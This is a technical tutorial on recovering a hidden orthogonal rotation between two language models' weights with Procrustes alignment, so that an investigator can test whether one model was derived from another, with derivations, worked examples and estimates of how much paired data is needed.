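# Recovering a hidden rotation between two language models with orthogonal Procrustes alignment

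## Why a language model can be rotated without changing its outputs

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment is a linear algebra method for finding the rotation that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. The numbers inside a large language model depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so anyone who has the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) can rotate those coordinates and change practically every weight without changing the model's outputs. Procrustes alignment can recover that rotation if we know which vectors in the two models correspond.

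The typical user is an investigator who has the final weights of two models and wants to know whether one descends from the other. For example, an auditor might want to check a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch by comparing it with a suspected ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also mentions protecting developers' intellectual property and enforcing model licences.

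They call a model independent if its training began from its own random initialization, even if it learned from the same data as the reference model or learned to imitate that model's outputs (distillation). A model is derived if its weights descend from the reference model's weights through fine-tuning, further pretraining, pruning or some other editing. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) makes the same distinction, and also counts two models as related if they start from the same random seed, even if neither descends from the other.

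Comparing outputs does not always reveal whether one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, were from those of other models with the same architecture. CodeLlama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2, was further away than the original LLaMA 7B and a model called Amber, both of which started from their own random initializations. A copy that has only been rotated is easy to identify, because its outputs match the original's to within rounding error, and separate training runs do not produce such a match. Rotation becomes a useful disguise once someone has also trained the copy further, because then neither its outputs nor its weights match the original's.

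### The parts of a transformer that touch the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in its embedding table E, a matrix with one row of d numbers per vocabulary token. The token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector of d numbers that the model carries at each position in the text. The hidden dimension d is 896 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3,072 in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

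The stream then runs through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. In both blocks, an input matrix W_in reads the stream, a nonlinear computation follows, and an output matrix W_out turns the result back into d numbers, which the model adds to the stream. (In attention, W_in stands for the query, key and value matrices side by side.) Before each read, a normalization step rescales the vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into the model's output, one score per vocabulary token.

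An orthogonal matrix R is a square matrix with R Rᵀ = I, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying vectors by R preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Geometrically, R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, though both cases are usually called rotations.

### The proof

If we replace E with E' = E R, every vector x that enters the stream becomes x R. To keep the outputs fixed, every matrix that reads from the stream has to undo R first, and every matrix that writes to the stream has to apply R last.

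| Weights | Role | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding table E | writes | E R |
| Input matrices W_in of attention and MLP blocks | read | Rᵀ W_in |
| Output matrices W_out and their biases b_out | write | W_out R and b_out R |
| Unembedding W_U | reads | Rᵀ W_U |

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the two models are equivalent by following a vector through the network:

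1. The stream holds x R where the original model has x.
2. Normalization gives norm(x R) = norm(x) R.
3. The block reads norm(x) R Rᵀ W_in = norm(x) W_in. These are exactly the numbers it received before, so attention patterns, activation functions and everything else inside the block come out the same.
4. If the block used to add z to the stream, it now adds z R.
5. The sum is x R + z R = (x + z) R, and the next block starts from the situation in step 1.
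6. After the last layer, norm(x) R Rᵀ W_U = norm(x) W_U, so the scores agree.

Only step 2 needs an argument. The normalization in most recent models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

norm(x) = √d · x / √(‖x‖² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since ‖x R‖² = x R Rᵀ xᵀ = x xᵀ = ‖x‖², the denominator is the same for x R as for x, and the numerator is multiplied by R. *KroQuant* (2026) tested this numerically with a random rotation of 64 coordinates, and the two sides differed by at most 1.7 millionths, which is floating-point error. LayerNorm, an older normalization, failed the same test, with a difference of order 1.

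The proof never looks inside a block. It therefore holds for any kind of attention and any activation function, as long as the block touches the stream only through linear maps. (Attention heads also allow rotations of their own, but those never show in the stream.)

### Gains and mean subtraction

The RMSNorm in released models also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain after rescaling, which breaks step 2. In matrix form, this is norm(x) G, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains. A dense rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains, so it does not commute with G. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalization layer, the only orthogonal matrices that work are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. Sweeney also checked five public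 checkpoints and found that all of them meet this condition, so these models admit no dense rotation as released.

Because norm(x) G W_in = norm(x) (G W_in), one can store G W_in as the new input matrix and set all the gains to 1. The outputs do not change, and step 2 holds again. The gains of the final normalization can be folded into W_U in the same way. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gains changes only the unembedding, so the new model file must store two separate matrices.

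A file whose gains all equal 1 is thus a weak hint that someone prepared the model for rotation. Quantization tools such as *QuaRot* (2024) also set the gains to 1, for harmless reasons. Someone hiding a rotation could also insert arbitrary new gains and divide the rows of the next matrix by them. An investigator should therefore fold the gains of both models before comparing their input matrices. The embedding tables can be compared without this step because folding does not change them.

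LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, first subtracts the mean of all d coordinates from each coordinate. This multiplies the vector by M = I − (1/d) 1 1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. M removes the component along the all-ones direction, and a general rotation moves that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore subtract the mean earlier, replacing E by E M and each W_out by W_out M so that everything written to the stream already has mean zero. They fold the gains forward as before. The result is an RMSNorm model, which can be rotated without changing its outputs. The relation between the embeddings becomes E' = E M R, so the investigator first subtracts from each row of E its own mean. The centred rows have no component along the all-ones direction, but the other d − 1 directions determine where R sends it, up to sign.

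This method does not work on every architecture. In Google's Gemma-2, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains, each block's output passes through a further RMSNorm before the model adds it to the residual stream. The gains of that RMSNorm can't be folded into a later matrix because the addition comes directly after them. A dense rotation would need an additional d-by-d matrix at that point, which the standard Gemma-2 architecture does not include.

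### One rotation for the whole model

R must be the same in every layer because of the addition in step 5. If the stream arrives as x R₁ and a block writes z R₂, the sum x R₁ + z R₂ is a rotated version of x + z for all x and z only if R₁ = R₂.

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this limit when compressing models. They rotated the stream so that its least important directions came last, then deleted those coordinates from every matrix. On Llama 2 70B, this removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the model's performance on a set of standard tasks. Because the important directions differed from layer to layer, they wanted a different rotation for each block and had to insert an extra matrix R₁ᵀ R₂ into the path that carries the stream past the block. Those matrices add computation and change the architecture, so a concealer who wants the copy to load as an ordinary model of its kind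 cannot use them.

The investigator has to find only one unknown matrix, R, however many layers the model has. The investigator can estimate R from the embedding tables, then test the estimate by using it to predict every other matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

The rotation R still has many free parameters. A d-by-d matrix has d² entries, and the condition RᵀR = I imposes d(d+1)/2 independent equations on them, which leaves d(d−1)/2 free parameters. That is one angle for d = 2, 400,960 parameters for d = 896, and 8,386,560 for d = 4,096. Trying out rotations is hopeless at that size, but the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where d = 896, has about 136 million entries from which to determine the 400,960 unknowns.

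### Why comparing weights number by number fails

Suppose d = 2 and two tokens have embedding rows (3, 4) and (4, 3). Let R have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees. The new embedding rows are (−1.4, 4.8) and (0, 5). If one column of an input matrix is (2, 1), its dot products with the original embedding rows are 3·2 + 4·1 = 10 and 4·2 + 3·1 = 11. The rotated column Rᵀ(2, 1) is (0.4, 2.2), and its dot products with the new rows are also −1.4·0.4 + 4.8·2.2 = 10 and 0·0.4 + 5·2.2 = 11. Every entry has changed, but both embedding rows still have length 5 and their inner product is still 24. The example leaves out normalization, which would scale both models alike.

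Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two tables as long lists of numbers. It is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. In this example it is 0.6, the cosine of the rotation angle, and a 90-degree rotation would make it 0. In high dimensions, a random rotation also brings the similarity close to 0, so the two tables look unrelated. If the embedding rows are spread evenly over all directions, the similarity equals the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by d. The trace of a Haar-random rotation, one drawn uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, typically has an absolute value of about 1 whatever d is, so at d = 4,096 the similarity is roughly 0.0002 in size. Real tables are less even, but even in the most uneven case the similarity is typically only about 1/√d in size, which is under 0.02.

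In theory the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that trained models favour some coordinates over others, and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer. A dense rotation would mix the favoured coordinates with all the others. The rotated copy may then look unusual for a trained model, but that wouldn't show which model it came from.

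### Paired rows, and what they can settle

Each token's row in E' is its row in E multiplied by the same rotation R. Recovering R therefore requires paired rows, meaning vectors from the two models that represent the same thing.

Embedding rows take less compute to collect, because the investigator needs only the two weight files and the vocabulary lists that match rows to tokens, and never has to run either model. Zhang and Goldstein load one pair of matrices at a time, so the method runs on modest hardware. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 151,665 tokens for its 896 dimensions, which gives plenty of pairs of matching rows.

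The other source is activations. The investigator runs the same text, called the probe data, through both models and records the residual stream at the same positions. Because all layers share R, each vector recorded from the copy is R times the matching vector from the original, at any depth. This method requires enough computing power to run both models and access to their internal values, which an ordinary chat service does not provide. It does not require the copy's embedding table.

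*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy scheme in which a client rotates a model with a secret R, uploads its layers to an untrusted server, and keeps the fine-tuned embedding table locally. The server sees any number of rotated vectors but not which tokens they represent. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that a server that knew some of the plaintext might mount stronger attacks. Known plaintext would give it the paired rows that Procrustes alignment needs.

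An investigator can use paired rows to ask whether a rotation links the two models, which rotation it is, and whether the link shows common origin. These questions need different evidence. A fitting procedure returns a best rotation for any two sets of paired rows, even unrelated ones, so obtaining an estimate is not evidence of a link. To test for a link, the investigator checks how well the estimated rotation aligns vectors that were not used in the fit. Good alignment on those vectors still does not establish common origin, because models that started from separate random initializations can also partly align under a rotation. Zhang and Goldstein therefore treat recovering the rotation separately from calculating a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as well by chance.

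## The closed-form solution and how to compute it

Given paired rows, the investigator looks for the orthogonal matrix that carries the rows of E as close as possible to the matching rows of E'. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

minimise ‖E R − E'‖² over all R with RᵀR = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The problem is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims, or cut off their limbs, to make them fit his bed. Schönemann (1966), in *A Generalized Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, solved the problem for any two tables of the same size. A 1952 solution worked only if the columns of each table were linearly independent.

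Ordinary least squares would find the best unrestricted d-by-d matrix, but most such matrices could not link a model to its disguised copy. Zhang and Goldstein prove that orthogonal matrices are the only linear maps that commute with RMSNorm. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), without normalization any invertible matrix could link the two models, and the angles between vectors would be arbitrary.

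The restriction also helps when data are scarce. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) aligned a model's internal vectors for factual claims in other languages with its vectors for the same claims in English, to improve its true-or-false verdicts. The model ranked a true claim above a false one 82.0% of the time without alignment, 85.3% with a Procrustes rotation and 78.6% with an unrestricted linear map. Unlike a rotation, the unrestricted map deletes every direction that the paired rows do not cover and rescales the others.

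### Derivation

Expanding the square gives

‖E R − E'‖² = ‖E R‖² + ‖E'‖² − 2 tr(Rᵀ Eᵀ E')

where tr is the trace. Rotation preserves lengths, so ‖E R‖² = ‖E‖², and only the last term depends on R. Let M = EᵀE', a d-by-d matrix (not the mean-subtraction matrix that had the letter M in the previous section). The problem is now to maximise tr(RᵀM).

The singular value decomposition writes M as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d ≥ 0, the singular values. The trace of a product does not change when the last factor moves to the front, so

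tr(RᵀM) = tr(RᵀU S Vᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀU S) = z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + … + z_dd s_d

where Z = VᵀRᵀU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal. Its rows have length 1, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is at most s₁ + … + s_d. It reaches that bound when Z = I, which means

R̂ = U Vᵀ

The squared distance that remains is ‖E‖² + ‖E'‖² − 2(s₁ + … + s_d).

R̂ is the polar factor of M. If E' = E R exactly, then M = (EᵀE) R, where EᵀE only stretches space along perpendicular axes. Taking the polar factor removes the stretching and leaves the rotation, so R̂ = R.

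Schönemann computed U and V separately, as the eigenvectors of MMᵀ and MᵀM. This leaves the sign of each column undetermined, so he then flipped columns until all diagonal entries of UᵀMV were non-negative. Modern routines for the singular value decomposition return matching signs, but anyone who computes the two sets of eigenvectors separately still has to correct the signs.

### An example in two dimensions

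Let E have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let R turn every row by 90 degrees. E' then has the rows (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and

M = EᵀE' = [[−1, 5], [−2, 1]]

The top left entry, for instance, is 2·0 + 0·(−1) + 1·(−1) = −1. A rotation by θ has the rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ), so

tr(RᵀM) = (M₁₁ + M₂₂) cos θ + (M₁₂ − M₂₁) sin θ = 0·cos θ + 7 sin θ

The trace is largest at θ = atan2(M₁₂ − M₂₁, M₁₁ + M₂₂) = atan2(7, 0) = 90 degrees, where it equals 7. Here atan2(y, x) is the angle of the point (x, y) from the positive x-axis. Both tables have squared size 7, so the remaining squared distance is 7 + 7 − 2·7 = 0. The best reflection has a trace of only √13 ≈ 3.6 and leaves a squared distance of about 6.8.

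If the last row of E' changes to (−1, 1.3), M becomes [[−1, 5.3], [−2, 1.3]] and the estimate becomes atan2(7.3, 0.3) ≈ 87.6 degrees. This estimate leaves a squared distance of 0.078, whereas the true rotation of 90 degrees leaves 0.090. The estimate fits better than the true rotation because it partly fits the error in the data. The fit on the rows used for estimation therefore always makes the estimate look somewhat better than it is.

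### Uniqueness and reflections

The solution is unique exactly when M is invertible, meaning all d singular values are positive. This requires at least d paired rows. If M has only r positive singular values, R can map the remaining d − r directions in any way that keeps it orthogonal, and Ahmad and colleagues show that this leaves (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 free parameters. They had 750 pairs, which fix at most 749 directions after centring. For d = 4,096, about 5.6 million of the 8.4 million parameters of R remain undetermined.

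Their rotations still worked on new claims because at least 98.3% of the squared length of the new vectors lay in directions that the fit had covered. A rotation can fit new text of the same kind well even if it is mostly arbitrary, but such a rotation would fail on the layer weights, which use all d directions.

Schönemann's worked example is also ambiguous. It maps four points on the x-axis to a line at 45 degrees. The text describes the result as a 45-degree rotation, but the printed matrix, with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), is a reflection. Reversing the signs of the second row gives the true rotation, which fits equally well because all four original points have a y-coordinate of zero.

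Crystallographers need a rotation with determinant +1, because a mirrored molecule is a different molecule. Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019), in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, prove that the best such rotation is U D Vᵀ, where D is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry replaced by the determinant of U Vᵀ. If U Vᵀ is a reflection, D reverses the direction with the smallest singular value, s_d, which adds 4s_d to the squared distance.

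For language models, the extra step of forcing a pure rotation is a mistake. The proof that rotation preserves a model's outputs uses only R Rᵀ = I, which reflections also satisfy, so a concealer can plant a reflection instead. An investigator who insists on a pure rotation would then get one direction backwards. When M is not invertible, the determinant of an estimate doesn't show whether the hidden map is a rotation or a reflection. For Llama 3.2 3B, 12 of the 21 maps that Ahmad and colleagues fitted were reflections, and for each one a pure rotation fit equally well.

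### Centring and scaling

Centring a table means subtracting its average row from every row. (LayerNorm instead subtracts each vector's own mean from its entries.) Lawrence and colleagues prove that if E' differs from E by a shift as well as a rotation, the best solution makes the two average rows coincide. Centring both tables therefore removes the shift and leaves an ordinary Procrustes problem.

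An exact copy has no shift, so its average row is the original's average row times R. Centring therefore leaves the estimate unchanged as long as M stays invertible. Centring matters more for judging the fit. If the rows in each table share a large common component, the best rotation will roughly line up the two components, and every pair of rows will look similar even if the models are unrelated.

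A concealer can also multiply E and all the output matrices by a positive factor g in addition to rotating them, because RMSNorm cancels any positive factor common to the whole residual stream, as Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. This does not affect the estimate R̂, since multiplying E' by g multiplies the singular values by g and leaves U and V unchanged. The investigator can recover the factor afterwards as g = (s₁ + … + s_d)/‖E‖². A negative factor is a positive one combined with the orthogonal matrix −I, so R̂ includes the sign.

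### Why accuracy does not depend on the planted rotation

Suppose someone rotates E' further by an orthogonal matrix Q. The new cross-product matrix is

EᵀE'Q = M Q = U S (VᵀQ)

Since VᵀQ is orthogonal, the right-hand side is already a singular value decomposition. Its polar factor, and therefore the new estimate, is U VᵀQ = R̂Q. Zhang and Goldstein prove the corresponding result with the extra matrix on the left.

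This makes it much easier to test the method. The usual measure of accuracy is the normalised trace, tr(RᵀR̂)/d, where R is the true rotation and R̂ is the estimate. It equals the cosine of the angle between a direction rotated by R and the same direction rotated by R̂, averaged over all directions. Exact recovery gives 1. An estimate unrelated to R typically gives a value about 1/d in size, which is practically 0. In the two-dimensional example, an error of 2.4 degrees gives 0.9992.

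With Q planted, the true rotation is RQ and the estimate is R̂Q, so the normalised trace is

tr(QᵀRᵀR̂Q)/d = tr(RᵀR̂)/d

Q no longer appears, so an experimenter can leave the altered copy unrotated (R = I) and compute tr(R̂)/d. The result holds for every rotation a concealer might have applied to that copy.

The argument assumes that the concealer applies the rotation last. If the concealer rotates first and then adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, the conclusion still holds on average, because rotating such noise doesn't change its distribution. But quantization rounds each coordinate separately, so rounding a rotated table produces different errors from rotating a rounded one. Training with Adam also depends on the coordinates, so training a rotated copy may not give the same result as rotating a trained one.

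The normalised trace requires the true R, so it is useful only in experiments. In a real case, the investigator has to rely on the held-out fit.

### The full procedure

1. Match the rows. Pair the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and set aside a random tenth of the pairs for testing. Drop padding rows: the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 151,936 rows for 151,665 tokens. (If the row order is unknown, the investigator has to recover it first.)
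2. Fold the normalization gains of both models into the matrices that follow them. For models with LayerNorm, also move the mean subtraction into the weights.
3. Centre both tables and compute M = EᵀE' from the pairs that were not set aside.
4. Compute M = U S Vᵀ and take R̂ = U Vᵀ. Singular values close to zero mean that the data do not determine R̂ in some directions.
5. Rotate the examined model's layers back, replacing each input matrix W_in' by R̂ W_in' and each output matrix W_out' by W_out' R̂ᵀ.
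6. Check the held-out fit. Compare E R̂ with E' on the pairs set aside, and compare the layers from step 5 with those of the reference model.

Step 6 provides most of the evidence, because Procrustes alignment can make unrelated data look related. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a rotation can map any set of up to d perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other such set of the same size. So with far fewer pairs than dimensions, the rotation fits the pairs used to estimate it almost perfectly, even if the pairing is meaningless. More data reduces this problem but does not remove it. For two tables of independent random numbers with 128,000 rows and d = 4,096, the best rotation still gives a cosine similarity of about 0.15 on the rows used to find it, and about 0 on other rows.

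A useful control is to shuffle the rows of one table, rerun the whole procedure and measure the fit. Ahmad and colleagues did this for all eight of their models, and the correctly paired data fit better each time.

Comparing layers entry by entry can fail even if R̂ is right. The order of the neurons inside an MLP block is arbitrary, as is the order of attention heads, and a concealer can shuffle both without changing the residual stream. If the neurons were shuffled, the columns of W_in after step 5 would match the reference model's columns but in a different order. The investigator can pair the columns by similarity, or compare W_in W_inᵀ, which is the same for every column order.

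The query and key matrices of an attention head can also change in ways that cancel when the two are multiplied. Li and Shen therefore compare heads by their query-key and value-output matrix products.

### What it costs

For a model with d = 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters in its layers, the main steps need roughly the following amounts of arithmetic.

| Step | Formula | Operations |
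| --- | --- | --- |
| Form M | 2nd² | 4.3 trillion |
| Singular value decomposition of M | about 20d³ | 1.4 trillion |
| Rotate one d-by-d matrix back | 2d³ | 0.14 trillion |
| Rotate all layers back | 2d × 7 billion | 57 trillion |

A processor that sustains a trillion operations per second forms M in about four seconds. The decomposition is hard to spread over many cores, so it takes longer than its operation count suggests, but it should still finish within about a minute. Rotating all the layers back takes another minute and about as much arithmetic as running the model on 4,096 tokens. Rotating back a few layers is usually enough for a first check.

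The computation also needs little memory. Each embedding table takes about 2.1 gigabytes in single precision, but M takes only 67 megabytes, and the investigator can build it from blocks of rows without loading either table in full.

The solution can be computed faster on a graphics processor without the singular value decomposition. Zhang and Goldstein apply a sequence of polynomials to M, using only matrix multiplications. Each polynomial pushes all the singular values closer to 1 and leaves U and V unchanged. Singular values near zero converge slowly, and the answer is unreliable in the corresponding directions whichever method is used.

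The MLP blocks require the most computation. To match neurons, Zhang and Goldstein take polar factors of matrices with one row per neuron, often 14,000 to 20,000 rows. With 14,336 neurons, this takes about 43 times as much computation as the polar factor for d = 4,096. They suggest computing the polar factor for only one of the block's three matrices if the noise is tolerable.

### Which rows to use

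The embedding tables are the natural place to start because their rows are already labeled by token. The unembedding table adds a second row for each token. In a rotated copy, W_U' = RᵀW_U, so W_U'ᵀ = W_Uᵀ R, the same relation that holds between E' and E. The investigator can either fold the final gains, scale the tables to similar size, and add W_U W_U'ᵀ to M, or keep the unembedding for the held-out check.

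The unembedding table is usually more useful as a check on the rotation than as extra data for estimating it. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already provides 31 rows per dimension, so adding more would improve the estimate little. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, a rotation estimated from the first that also aligns the second has passed a test on weights that were not used to estimate it. The test is much weaker if the original model used one table for both, because the unembedding is then the embedding table with the final gains folded in.

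A single fit can also combine many weight matrices. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) stacked the weights along each model's residual path into one tall matrix and solved a single Procrustes problem. They needed common coordinates to average the weights of independently trained models. The stack can include the embedding table and all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, but the layer matrices supply valid pairs only if the neurons and heads are in the same order in both models. Li and Shen suggest alternating between estimating the rotation and matching neurons and heads. Theus and colleagues also allow models of different widths by replacing R with a rectangular matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

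The investigator can use activations instead if the copy's embedding table is missing, or to test the layers at the same time. In models that do not add position vectors, the activations before the first layer are the embedding rows of the tokens in the text, so M is EᵀE' with each token weighted by how often it occurs, and common words dominate the estimate. Deeper activations also depend on the weights of all the layers below, so a good fit there is evidence that more of the model matches.

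This method gives 100,000 pairs at every layer from a text of 100,000 tokens. Ahmad and colleagues had so few only because they recorded a single position per claim. It is best to set aside whole documents for testing, because neighbouring positions in the same text share much of their content.

Both models must split the text into the same tokens, or the positions will not correspond. Ahmad and colleagues found that the tokenizer loaded for one of their models silently discarded all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. They now convert every prompt to tokens and back, and require the result to match the original exactly before they record anything.

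The server in the privacy scheme of Yukhimchuk and colleagues has only the layer weights to work with, because it has neither table and doesn't know which text produced the activations. The client also applies a second secret matrix to the other side of each layer matrix, so W becomes O W Uᵀ with both O and U unknown to the server. The researchers attacked their own scheme by solving a Procrustes problem for one unknown while holding the other fixed, then switching, and also by comparing products in which one unknown cancels. None of their attacks put the correct token among its top ten guesses more than 1.3% of the time, compared with over 35% when the client sent unrotated vectors. These results don't rule out better attacks, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues say that the rotation turns token recovery into an alignment problem without making it impossible in principle.

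## How much paired data is needed: the theory

For an exact rotated copy, n linearly independent rows fix R on the n directions they span. R can still map the other d − n directions in any way that keeps it orthogonal. These remaining choices correspond to the elements of O(d − n), the set of all orthogonal matrices of size d − n.

An estimate from n noise-free rows is correct on n directions and arbitrary on the rest, so its normalised trace is about n/d. With d = 4,096, 2,048 rows give a normalised trace of about 0.5 and leave 2.1 million parameters free. With d − 1 rows, the only remaining choice is whether R keeps or flips the last direction. *Perturbation analysis of the orthogonal procrustes problem* (Söderkvist, 1993) studies the version that excludes reflections, where d − 1 rows are enough. A concealer may have used a reflection, so an investigator needs all d rows.

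Vocabularies are far larger than this minimum. For d = 4,096, the minimum is about 3% of a 128,000-token vocabulary, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B it is 0.6%. The rest of the table matters when the copy is not exact.

### The error caused by random noise

Suppose E' = E R + N, where the entries of N are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Rotating this noise doesn't change its distribution, so we can set R = I without changing the size of the error.

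1. If the noise is small, the estimate is close to the identity: R̂ ≈ I + Ω, where Ωᵀ = −Ω. The entry ω_ij of Ω is the angle in radians by which R̂ wrongly turns the plane of coordinates i and j. There are d(d − 1)/2 such planes.
2. Choose coordinates along the eigenvectors of EᵀE, with eigenvalues L₁, …, L_d. If x_i is a row's i-th coordinate, the sum of x_i² over all rows is L_i, and the sum of x_i x_j is 0 for i ≠ j.
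3. Turning plane (i, j) by ω_ij adds ω_ij x_i to a row's coordinate j and subtracts ω_ij x_j from its coordinate i.
4. Because the sums of x_i x_j are 0, the shifts for different planes are uncorrelated, and least squares can fit each angle separately. If e_i is the noise in coordinate i, the fitted angle is the sum over all rows of (x_i e_j − x_j e_i), divided by L_i + L_j.
5. The variance of that sum is s²(L_i + L_j), so the variance of the angle is

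Var(ω_ij) = s²/(L_i + L_j)

Procrustes recovers the angle more precisely in planes where the rows are longer. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, L₁ + L₂ = 7, so changing one entry by 0.3 gives a predicted error of 0.3/7 radians, or 2.5 degrees, compared with an exact error of 2.4 degrees.

To second order, the normalised trace is 1 minus the sum of all ω_ij² divided by d. Its expected value is therefore

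1 − (s²/d) · Σ_{i<j} 1/(L_i + L_j)

If the rows are spread evenly over all directions and their entries have typical size t, every L_i equals n t². The sum then has d(d − 1)/2 equal terms, and the normalised trace is about

1 − d s²/(4 n t²)

The loss is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to n/d, the number of rows per dimension.

### How many rows that means

For a loss of 0.01, the formula gives n = 25 d (s/t)². With d = 4,096 and noise as large as the signal (s = t), this is about 102,000 rows. The estimated rotation is then off by about 0.13 degrees in each of the 8.4 million planes, and together these errors turn a typical direction by about 8 degrees.

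At a tenth of that noise, the formula gives only 1,024 rows, which cannot determine R because they span only a quarter of the space. At least d independent rows are needed. Even d rows may be too few, because random rows never spread perfectly evenly, and when n is close to d they barely cover some directions. For Gaussian rows, the expected loss is at most d s²/(4(n − d)t²), which follows from the inequality 1/(L_i + L_j) ≤ (1/L_i + 1/L_j)/4 and the known average of 1/L_i. So d extra rows always make up for the unevenness.

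| Noise relative to signal (s/t) | Evenly spread rows | Random rows, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4,096 (the minimum for any noise) | 5,120 |
| 0.5 | 25,600 | 29,696 |
| 1 | 102,400 | 106,496 |
| 2 | 409,600 | 413,696 |

These numbers are for d = 4,096 and a loss of 0.01. A full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is enough for the first three lines. At s = t, that vocabulary gives a loss of 0.008, and the 151,665 tokens of Qwen2.5-0.5B give 0.0015.

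The estimated rotation R̂ can be much more accurate than the fit suggests, because the noise affects each row separately and R̂ averages over all the rows. At s = t, half of E' is noise, so even the true rotation gives a cosine similarity of only 0.71 between E R and E'. An estimate with a normalised trace of 0.99 has a held-out cosine similarity of 0.70.

If the two tables are related by a rotation plus random noise, the investigator can also estimate the loss without knowing R. The squared distance that remains after the fit is about s²(nd − d(d − 1)/2), since fitting each free parameter of R removes about s². The investigator can solve this for s², then put s² and the eigenvalues of EᵀE into the general formula to get the expected loss.

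Pumir, Singer and Boumal (2019) prove in *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* that for any fixed set of points (here, embedding rows), enough noise makes it almost impossible for any method to tell a rotation Q from its opposite −Q. A full embedding table is far from this limit. With 128,000 rows and d = 4,096, the noise would have to be about 23,000 times as large as the signal before the best test chose wrongly 16% of the time. Estimating the millions of angles in an unknown rotation is much harder than choosing between two given candidates.

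Published alignments use similar numbers of rows. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) aligned the activations of Pythia models of many sizes with those of the largest one, using 26,074 text sequences for 5,120 dimensions, or about five rows per dimension. That would keep the loss below 0.01 if the rows were evenly spread and the noise were at most about 0.4 times the signal. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) aligned pairs of text-embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector of at most 1,024 numbers. The benefit of extra documents levelled off after roughly 10,000. These models were trained separately, so part of the mismatch is probably systematic and would remain however many documents were used.

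### Why activations need more care

Paired activations usually give less information about the rotation than the same number of embedding rows, because both the vectors and their errors are correlated within a document. In the extreme case where every vector and its error appeared ten times, 100,000 positions would give only as much information as 10,000 distinct ones.

The larger problem is that activations are spread very unevenly across directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the residual stream in the middle of ten models and found that a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few positions, often the first. Early MLP blocks produce these values, which create attention sinks, positions that attract attention from the rest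 of the text regardless of their content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main reason middle-layer representations look compressed into few dimensions.

If one direction carries a share w of the variance, all the others have to share the remaining 1 − w. Their eigenvalues shrink by that factor, and almost every plane consists of two such directions. The loss therefore becomes about

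d s²/(4 n t² (1 − w))

where t still measures the typical size of all entries, including the massive ones. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, w is 0.969, so the investigator needs about 32 times as many rows as for evenly spread data. With noise at a tenth of the signal and a target loss of 0.01, that makes about 33,000 rows instead of the 4,096 minimum. In Qwen2.5-7B the factor is about 890, and the same target takes roughly 800,000 rows. These numbers are still optimistic, because the formula treats all the remaining directions as equal.

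The factor 1/(1 − w) also appears in Delisle and Tan's results on sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct activations from a limited number of learned features. For Qwen2.5-7B, their autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Similarly, if a rotation maps the dominant direction correctly, its held-out fit on raw activations will look nearly perfect even if the other 3,583 directions are wrong.

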